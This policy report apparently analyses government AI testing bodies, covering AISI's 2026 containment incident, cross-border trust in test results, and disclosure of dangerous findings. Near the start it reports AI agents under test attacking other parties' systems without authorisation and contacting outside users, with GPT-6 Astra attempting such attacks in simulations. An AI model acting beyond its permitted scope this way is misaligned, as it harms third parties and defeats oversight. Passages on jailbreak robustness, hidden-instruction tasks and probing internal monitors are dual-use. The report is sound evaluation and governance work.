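AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It helped GitHub, the site where most of the activity took place, remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluations. With help from the NCSC, AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, which it described as the first phase of the work. By then it had also used simulations to test for similar behaviour. In these, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

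### What the incident did to AISI's standing

An incident like this is especially damaging to a testing body because others accept its results on trust. A developer that lends AISI a model without safeguards relies on AISI to contain it. AISI had also published software and guidelines for running AI agents safely, so it failed at something it advises others on.

Outside reaction was fairly restrained. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that "It happened again", this time with AISI having "accidentally attacked other companies". The security expert Schneier (2026) presented it in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* as another example of AI agents pursuing a goal in unapproved ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own, which made AISI look less careless by comparison. However, a government body that checks companies' work should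 arguably meet a higher standard than the companies do.

AISI's openness probably helped its credibility. It discovered the activity itself, published an account by 5 August and listed its own errors. It could hardly have kept the incident secret, since the agents had left messages on a public website. But it could have blamed the models and left out the faulty instructions. It did neither, which gives readers somewhat more reason to believe its other reports.

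The best evidence that developers still trusted AISI came in November. According to Constantin, AISI had access for four days before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to a version without the safeguards against hacking. OpenAI would probably not have allowed this if it thought AISI could not contain the model. In September, the White House had asked companies to hold models back from AISI. The reported reason was that the companies were American, so the request was probably not a result of the incident.

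Someone outside AISI still needs to check its new controls, because AISI itself decided that they were good enough to resume testing. The December results suggest that it has more to do. After the incident, AISI promised additional checks that its tasks were set up correctly, but a set-up error on Zero Energy gave the models access they were not meant to have. The error did no harm outside the range, but it made AISI's most important result of the year slightly easier to dispute.

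## Producing results that other governments believe

A correct test result can still fail to persuade another government. Its officials usually cannot repeat the test, so they have to judge the testers instead.

### What makes a result believable

Suppose a foreign official thinks that a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. An impartial testing body calls 90% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 10% of harmless ones. If it calls the new model dangerous, the official should conclude that the chance it is dangerous is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

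Suppose half of a rival's models are dangerous, and a testing body that wants them to look bad raises the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. When it reports a danger, other governments can be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% confident that the model is dangerous, even if the report is right and the work behind it was careful. But when it calls a model harmless, they can be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% confident that it is.

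The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why independence matters and why unwelcome findings are valuable. A testing body gains credibility abroad when it clears a competitor's product or criticises a company that its own ministers are courting. AISI's November letter, which warned the prime minister about losing control of AI, is similar evidence of independence. CAISI will find it harder to show independence because its mandate includes promoting American dominance and some of its officials reportedly answer to the White House.

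Independence does not prevent honest mistakes. If testers disclose their methods, outsiders can look for errors without access to the model, though testers must withhold some material on hacking and weapons. A second team that repeats the work can catch errors that no reader would notice. Admitting errors also helps credibility, as AISI's account of its July incident probably did, but not if the same kind of error keeps happening.

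### Dual_EC_DRBG: distrust that spread

In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption that later damaged the agency's reputation. The method relied on two constants whose origin the standard did not explain. In 2007 Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number could predict the rest of the method's output after seeing about 32 bytes of it.

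Nobody could prove that the secret number existed, and NIST kept the method in its standard until after the 2013 leaks about the NSA.

The damage spread to other NSA encryption designs. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two of them, Simon and Speck, after experts from allied countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected, although nobody had found a back door in either. The designs may have been sound, but the experts no longer trusted the NSA enough to assume so.

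NIST recovered some trust by running an open competition, starting in 2016, for encryption that could resist quantum computers. Teams from many countries entered, and anyone could try to break their designs in public.

The comparison with AI fails because Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published standard to find the weakness, and outsiders cannot examine a closed model in the same way. A biased AI tester would not need a mathematical trick either. It could lower a model's score by giving it too few attempts, which would look to outsiders like an ordinary way to save money.

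### Huawei: findings that did not settle the question

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened and funded a centre in Banbury where British specialists with security clearances examined its equipment. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official oversaw the centre and published annual reports.

Although Huawei paid for the testing, the reports were harsh. In 2019 the board described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could offer only limited assurance about the risk to British networks. The testers had struggled for years to confirm that the code they inspected was the code running in the equipment. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

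Both sides of the argument could use these findings. Huawei's defenders pointed out that nobody had found a deliberate back door, and its opponents asked why Britain would build a network from badly written software. Australia had already barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. In January 2020, Britain decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of British 5G networks. American sanctions then cut the company off from its usual chips, and the Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could vouch for products built with replacements. In July, Britain reversed its decision and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

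Governments believed the centre's engineering findings, but they were mainly arguing about whether to depend on a company that the Chinese government might one day direct, and inspecting existing equipment could not settle that question.

AI testers have a somewhat easier question to answer, because a model that can break into a hardened network can do so no matter who owns it. A good test therefore settles more of the argument than the Banbury reports could. But the Banbury staff had Huawei's source code and several years to study it, while AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

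### The 737 MAX: when acceptance ended

For decades, regulators around the world largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of American aircraft and repeated little of the work. AI testing bodies would like other governments to accept their results in the same way.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and Britain, Singapore and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA was still saying then that it saw no basis for grounding the model, but it did so on 13 March.

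The other regulators had stopped assuming that the FAA was right before they finished any investigation of their own. It later emerged how much of the certification work the FAA had left to Boeing's employees. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. The European regulator, which had done its own review and test flights, took another two months to agree, and China took more than a year.

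A faulty AI test result could go unnoticed for much longer than a faulty aircraft approval. Investigators know when and where a plane crashed and what type it was, but if a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's network, they may never learn which model helped. Aviation regulators could also close their own airspace to the 737 MAX, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The FAA's approvals carried weight under formal agreements between states, but no such agreement covers AI tests.

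### The Network and its members

Governments have tried to build some of this trust through the Network. Ten countries and the EU agreed to form it in Seoul in May 2024, and it began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Germany and Italy, which CFG listed among the countries joining the Seoul agreement, are not members, though both take part indirectly through the EU. Kenya, the only African member, was not part of that agreement. India and China have institutes but are not members.

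In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their institutes. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. The membership had not changed when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

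No member has formally left, but the United States has become a less predictable partner. It helped lead the first joint exercise, took part in the second and missed the third. It then hosted the San Diego meeting, after which CAISI (2026) said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. The Network still uses American methods. The third exercise used the American version of a hacking benchmark, and the Network's first guide for evaluators draws most heavily on a NIST draft.

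Some members also work in pairs. South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak private data during ordinary office and customer-service work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* traces the question to the Network's last exercise. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants, as the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

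### What the joint exercises found

The Network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after July 2025. All three were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so the scores are better evidence about testing than about the models.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to stick to a text it had been given, and its performance in several languages, including Swahili and Yoruba.

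In early 2025, Singapore led a test of whether AI models' safeguards hold in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. People judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, with slightly worse results in most languages than in English. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili they held only about half the time for at least one model.

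Translation caused trouble from the start, with software repeatedly producing Mandarin instead of Cantonese. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid. Even so, when a model's answers in English and another language got different verdicts, over 80% of the differences came from the answers themselves rather than from inconsistent judging.

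The institutes also tried using a third AI model as a judge. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. When they disagreed, the model had most often accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

In July 2025, nine members tested AI agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two separate sets of tests.

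Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent could pass by refusing a criminal request or by finishing a harmless task without obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. The AI judges did worse than in the previous exercise. The better judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

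On tasks involving private information, the smaller model scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. A government that saw only the score would have wrongly concluded that the model was safer in Farsi. Canada's team read the records and found that the agents often failed to operate the translated tools, which kept them from carrying out harmful instructions. The team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

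Britain led the hacking tests, with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The teams tested two open-weight models, which the report calls E and F, on two public sets of puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and the harder Cybench (40 tasks). They then changed one setting at a time. "Temperature" in the table is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

| Change | Model E's success rate | Model F's success rate |
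|---|---|---|
| From Intercode to Cybench | 67.5% to 10.5% | 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Extra instructions on how to reason (Intercode) | 67.5% to about 62% | 56.5% to between 51% and 56% |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 (Intercode) | Fell by about two fifths | Little change |

The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than anything else. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, the effect of the extra instructions was too small to separate from chance. Temperature mattered for one model but hardly at all for Model F, possibly because other settings limited Model F's randomness. Requiring every institute to use the same temperature would therefore make a comparison look fair while holding one model back.

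Doubling the computing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and by April 2026 AISI was testing a model that was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

### The British and American tests

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, they also planned to exchange staff and information about risks. They published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 at the end of that year.

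Unlike in the Network's exercises, the American and British institutes tested new, closed models before release, and each ran its own tests of the same broad abilities. For hacking, the American institute used public puzzles, while the British institute's set included private puzzles it had written itself. If two teams using different tests reach similar conclusions, a quirk of one test is unlikely to have produced the result.

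The arrangement had weaknesses as a way to earn other governments' trust. Both institutes depended on the developer for access, so both would have missed anything it withheld. They also came from closely allied countries with similar worries, so a sceptical government elsewhere might not treat their findings as independent.

### Has any government accepted another's result?

No government is publicly known to have dropped its own test of a frontier model because another country had already done one. The Network's exercises were very unlikely to cause this, since they used models that were already available and no decision depended on the scores.

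The members did rely on one another in a small way. In the fraud and privacy tests, Singapore ran the models, and the other institutes analysed the output without running everything again. Adan and colleagues found that, across all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France and South Korea tried variations in the last one. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record that either Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Canada is wealthy, so money does not fully explain the pattern, and either country may have chosen its role.

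This division of labour limits what each member can vouch for. Kenya's staff can say whether the Kiswahili made sense and whether the verdicts were reasonable, but they cannot confirm from their own work that the model ran correctly.

AISI has some standing with governments that cannot test unreleased models, but this is weaker acceptance than the FAA had, because these governments have no tests of their own to give up. The US government, the only one with comparable access, did not defer to AISI in September 2026, when the White House wanted its own review to come first.

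A regulator would show convincingly that it believed a foreign body's results if it waived part of its own review because that body had tested the same version of a model. The AI Office could in principle do this when checking a developer's compliance with the AI Act, since it can evaluate a model for that purpose only if other information is not enough. It would need to know that the foreign test covered the same dangers, and it would probably want the full records. Commercial secrecy, national security and differences in legal powers make those records hard to share.

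### Do shared methods spread shared mistakes?

If every institute uses the same test, a fault in it affects all their results, and their agreement makes a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose two teams each miss a danger 20% of the time. Both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but may both miss it 20% of the time if they use the same flawed test.

This problem arose in the July 2025 exercise. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually "encrypt.py", and the wrong name directly caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues concluded that the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.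 Any institute that reuses these tasks will have the same faults in its tests unless someone checks the tasks first.

Nine institutes put their names to the report, but it still contains an error. According to the body of the report, higher temperatures hurt Model E and barely affected Model F, but the recommendations at the end swap the two models.

Abandoning shared methods would be worse, though. If two institutes use different tests and get different scores, neither can tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests. Shared tests also give more people a chance to find faults, as long as they read the records as well as the scores. Staff discovered the file name error by searching the transcripts for signs of technical faults.

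A sensible compromise is to share some parts of a test and vary others. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guide, recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to find the most it can do. It also advises checking AI judges' scores against human judgments and varying the questions, so that a quirk shared by some of them affects the result less.

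The guide covers only automatically graded tests that others have already built. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, how to interpret results, and most of the special problems of testing agents. Governments most need to believe one another in these areas. The Network plans to turn to agents next.

When a finding might lead a government to restrict a model or warn its hospitals, a second institute should design its own test, as the British and Americans did in 2024. That is expensive, and few bodies have both the staff and the access. The others could still ask for transcripts of a few attempts and check whether the model did what the score implies. Canada's team did much the same with the Farsi results without having run the model.

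## Deciding what to publish, share with allies or keep secret

A testing body can convince other governments only of results it discloses, but a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks may also help criminals. The testing body therefore has to decide, for each finding, which details to disclose and to whom.

### Five ways to handle a finding

| Option | Who gains | Who loses or runs a risk | Tester's reputation |
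|---|---|---|---|
| Full public report | Defenders, the public, and states without testers of their own | The developer, if the result is bad; everyone, if attackers or rival states can reuse the methods | Grows most, because outsiders can check the work and also see its mistakes |
| Public summary without methods | Defenders and the public, who learn what to prepare for | Outside experts, who cannot check it; attackers learn which models are worth using | Rests on the tester's past record |
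| Private report to the developer | The developer, which can repair the flaw quietly, and its customers | The public, if the developer does nothing; users of other models with the same flaw | Grows among companies and nowhere else |
| Sharing with allies | Allied governments and the networks they protect | Countries outside the group; the sender, if an ally leaks | Grows within the alliance |
| Classified finding | Spy agencies that want to use the weakness; attackers and rival states learn nothing from it | Defenders outside government, if someone else finds the same weakness | Gains nothing in public, and suffers if the secret comes out |

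A testing body can combine these options, for example by telling the developer first, then warning allies, and publishing a summary once the developer has fixed the flaw. Starting in private lets it decide later whether to share or publish, because nobody can take back a published method.

A private report of a flaw works best with a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. AISI cannot order a fix, so the prospect of publication is one of its few forms of pressure. It has to use that pressure sparingly, since an annoyed developer can stop sharing its models.

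Governments usually share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on without permission. This condition makes them more willing to share, but it may prevent the recipient from telling its own hospitals and banks why they should act.

### What AISI publishes

The AI Security Institute publishes a lot for an organisation that works with secret intelligence. It has published tests of new models, a report on its own July incident, and early lessons from its attempts to get past the internal monitors that watch frontier models.

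The AI Security Institute also publishes its estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders who already have access to the best closed models. A hospital can use the estimate to judge roughly how much time it has to fix its systems, and publishing it gives attackers very little help.

AISI still keeps some things back, such as its private puzzles and the weak safeguards that it reports to developers before release.

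### What the American centre stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The president had signed the order a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

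The White House did not publicly explain the instruction at the time. The Journal linked it to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A spokeswoman told the newspaper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may also have been related to a dispute over who reviews models.

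Senator Ted Budd's office released a letter from him to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and on 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press story reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

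The Associated Press's wording is too broad. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction, the centre published its findings on a Chinese open-weight model in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then reported a joint test with AISI of another Chinese model. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes a later report on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, but no report on an American model since June. The pause therefore seems to apply only to American models. It was probably still in force in early December, four months after the White House finished the framework that the order required.

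The pause changed less than the headlines suggested. NIST's list includes only a few of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, and its last public pre-release test of an American model is from 2024. The main loss is probably the reports CAISI might have written about Mythos and its successors.

Security is a respectable reason to treat the Chinese models differently. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so a report on it tells attackers little they could not find out themselves. But the exception also suits an office with instructions to promote American companies. The GLM-5.2 report noted that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, but also that it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. The security explanation would be more convincing if the centre published the same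 kind of report on an American open-weight model.

### How good is the case for secrecy?

The main argument for secrecy is that a test reveals weaknesses that attackers can use. This matters less when somebody can repair them quickly. The developer of a closed model can change the filters on its own servers, often within days, and publishing the method of attack after that does little harm. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If an encryption method has a weakness, thousands of organisations may need years to replace the method. A slow repair is a good reason to keep the method of attack secret for longer, but it's also a reason to warn people sooner, because they need more time.

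The other argument is that developers can train their models on a published test, which makes the score meaningless. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of a set of tasks, but its developer has trained it on the answers to 30% of them. It will solve all the tasks it has seen and 40% of the rest, for a score of

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.40) = 58%.

If the tester also has equally hard tasks that it has never published, the model will score about 40% on those, and the gap between the two scores will reveal the problem. The tester therefore has to keep some tasks secret, but it can still publish the scores and describe the kinds of task it used.

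There is only weak evidence that companies cooperate less with a tester that publishes, though some officials may also fear this. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra even though AISI regularly publishes its findings. A week before the pause became public, OpenAI also called for CAISI to be strengthened.

### How good is the case for openness?

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders cannot check a result they have not seen, so it persuades no one abroad. The first claim is clearly true. For example, as long as its reports on American models stay secret, the American centre cannot easily answer critics who suspect political interference.

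Close allies sometimes accept secret findings, but most countries are outside such alliances and have no strong testers of their own, so they can use only published results. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing frontier models will depend on technical credibility of the kind Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has, rather than on competition. AISI would find it hard to keep that credibility outside Britain's alliances if it stopped publishing.

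### Cryptography: a weakness that takes years to repair

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

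Later findings did affect systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the American testing centre about their progress, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

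The public heard about this on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not say which cryptographic methods were affected.

Many people found this baffling. Two days earlier Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the new post-quantum methods, and the NSA did not make clear whether it was referring to that research. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and by the weekend an American official was assuring people that "Bank accounts are not being drained."

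The affected methods did not stay very secret either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He could not give details, but he told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect much of the web. The agencies' silence left most experts guessing and made attackers' work only slightly harder.

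An ally accepted the secret finding. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. But Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. It is unclear whether British specialists had checked the mathematics themselves.

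### Did the NSA ask for a pause, and should it have?

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it. VandeHei also reports a request, but could not establish whether every company complied. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown and was proposing rules for later research. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

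In their joint statement, the companies neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they indirectly disagreed with a pause by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

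In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, especially when people need time to assess and repair them, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

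The disagreement depends largely on how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which favours Goldwasser because it suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model could do so too. The best argument for the NSA is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and a finished attack would be much more useful to a thief than a theoretical weakness. A narrower request would address much of that concern by letting researchers keep looking for weaknesses, including in the new post-quantum methods, but asking them not to build a full-scale attack on a method that people still use.

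However, a full attack is the easiest kind of result to prove. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run such an attack and see whether it recovers the keys, while experts often have to check subtler improvements by hand. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into two primes, so researchers could prove they had broken it without revealing how. They could publish the primes for a number that nobody had managed to split, and anyone could multiply them to check. But to do this, they would first have to build the attack that the NSA fears.

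Soghoian suggests briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk publicly. He also wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can gain from weaknesses that others have not fixed. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh secrecy against public safety in such cases, but Soghoian considers the process biased. Foreign users who remember the Dual_EC_DRBG affair will probably agree with him.

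The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so delay matters more here than with most flaws. Suppose a medical record must stay secret for ten years and a hospital needs two years to replace its encryption. A record sent just before the change is safe only if the old method holds for 12 years. If the government waits six months before warning the hospital, the old method has to hold for 12 and a half years, because new encryption cannot protect copies already stored. VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies expected, but it still came months after the private talks began.

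### A rule for publishing

A testing body should publish the result and the test conditions immediately, publish the method after the flaw is fixed, and withhold anything that would still work as a weapon. The delays below are starting points that a tester may need to change in an emergency.

| Part of the report | Publish? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, danger tested, safeguards on or off, computing budget, attempts, successes and known errors | Nearly always | On release day, or within two weeks of finishing a later test |
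| Advice to defenders, including which products or methods to replace | Nearly always | Immediately, even before the model's release |
| A way past a closed model's safeguards | Usually | After the repair; if there is none after 90 days, reveal that the flaw exists but not how to use it |
| Test tasks and transcripts | In part | When a harder test replaces the old one, often after 6 to 12 months |
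| Attacks on open-weight models or encryption that nobody can repair quickly | Seldom | After the most important users have switched; review every six months |
| Details of pathogens, working attack code for unrepaired systems, intelligence sources | Almost never | No set date; review every year |

Two weeks is realistic, since CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it nine days later. The rule would have meant naming the broad families of affected encryption methods on 2 December, along with the advice to replace them, while keeping the mathematics secret.

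When a testing body withholds a report, it should announce that the report exists, who decided to withhold it and when that person will reconsider. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. When the report comes out, readers can recompute the code to check that nobody has changed the text.

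## Turning test results into protection at home

A test result makes a country safer only when someone acts on it, by repairing a safeguard, patching a network or holding back a model. Testing bodies can seldom do these things themselves, so they rely on developers, cyber agencies, regulators and ministries. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test prompted an action or merely came before it.

### Repairs by developers

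The British government says that its testers regularly get flaws repaired. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), Narayan said that Britain worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards, but it names no model, flaw or repair. These two sources give the public no evidence of the repairs beyond the word of the tester and its minister.

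The developers have confirmed part of the claim. In September 2025, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI described how AISI and CAISI had found flaws in their systems and worked with the companies to fix them. Whittaker points out in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both companies had cooperated voluntarily.

OpenAI's account is more useful because it gives dates. AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the launch of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company said some led to fixes. After ChatGPT Agent's release, CAISI found two flaws in it that let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company benefits from appearing cooperative,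 but it also had to admit that its product was faulty, so its account is better evidence than a minister's statement.

### Warnings to operators

In April 2026 a British test result reached companies within days. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), citing AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable" at hacking than any model it had assessed. They asked boards to discuss the threat, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free early warnings.

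The letter also said that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The AI Security Institute is more careful. In February it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it could not say whether the even better results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a new trend. Over a year, doubling every four months produces an eightfold increase, while doubling every 4.7 months produces about a sixfold increase.

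Six days after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to the operators of essential services that it oversees. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them to assess the risk from frontier models and take action in line with their existing security duties, and said that Ofcom would check their progress. She called Mythos only "incrementally more capable", but her letter probably had more effect than the ministers' because Ofcom can enforce those duties.

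Britain would probably have issued a warning even without AISI. Anthropic's announcement had caused alarm, and The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that the governor of the Bank of England had warned of risks to the financial system. But Schneier and others thought early claims about Mythos might exaggerate the immediate threat. AISI gave ministers a way to check those claims without relying on the company selling the model.

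In December 2026, the NCSC went further and warned organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a summary by the security firm fromIT. The advice was not new, but the NCSC wanted organisations to follow it faster. There is no public count of how many did so after either warning.

### Ministries' own systems and purchases

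The best-documented repairs are to the government's own software. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which nine public organisations used frontier models to search their published code for flaws, with help from AISI and the NCSC. They identified 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on model usage, or about £32 per weakness before staff costs. They repaired all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

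One flaw meant that an outsider could run code on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment, and then steal the passwords and keys stored there. To avoid false alarms, one team passed each suspected flaw through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and then had a person check every line. These details come from the government's own account, and the 407 flaws include some that departments already knew about and had contained. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reports that a larger trial later found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments.

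There is no well-documented case of a ministry choosing or dropping a product because its own country's testing body had found a fault, even though the American centre has an agreement with the federal purchasing agency. Some ministries may have done so quietly, since governments seldom explain in public why a supplier lost a contract.

### Limited and delayed releases

In April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and gave it to selected users, including AISI, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. AISI's test therefore probably resulted from the restricted release rather than causing it.

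When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it cited security worries but published no test result to support them. Neither case shows that a testing body's finding delayed a release. A developer's dated statement that it had changed its launch plans after seeing a government test result would be better evidence, but companies have little reason to volunteer one.

### The American clearing house

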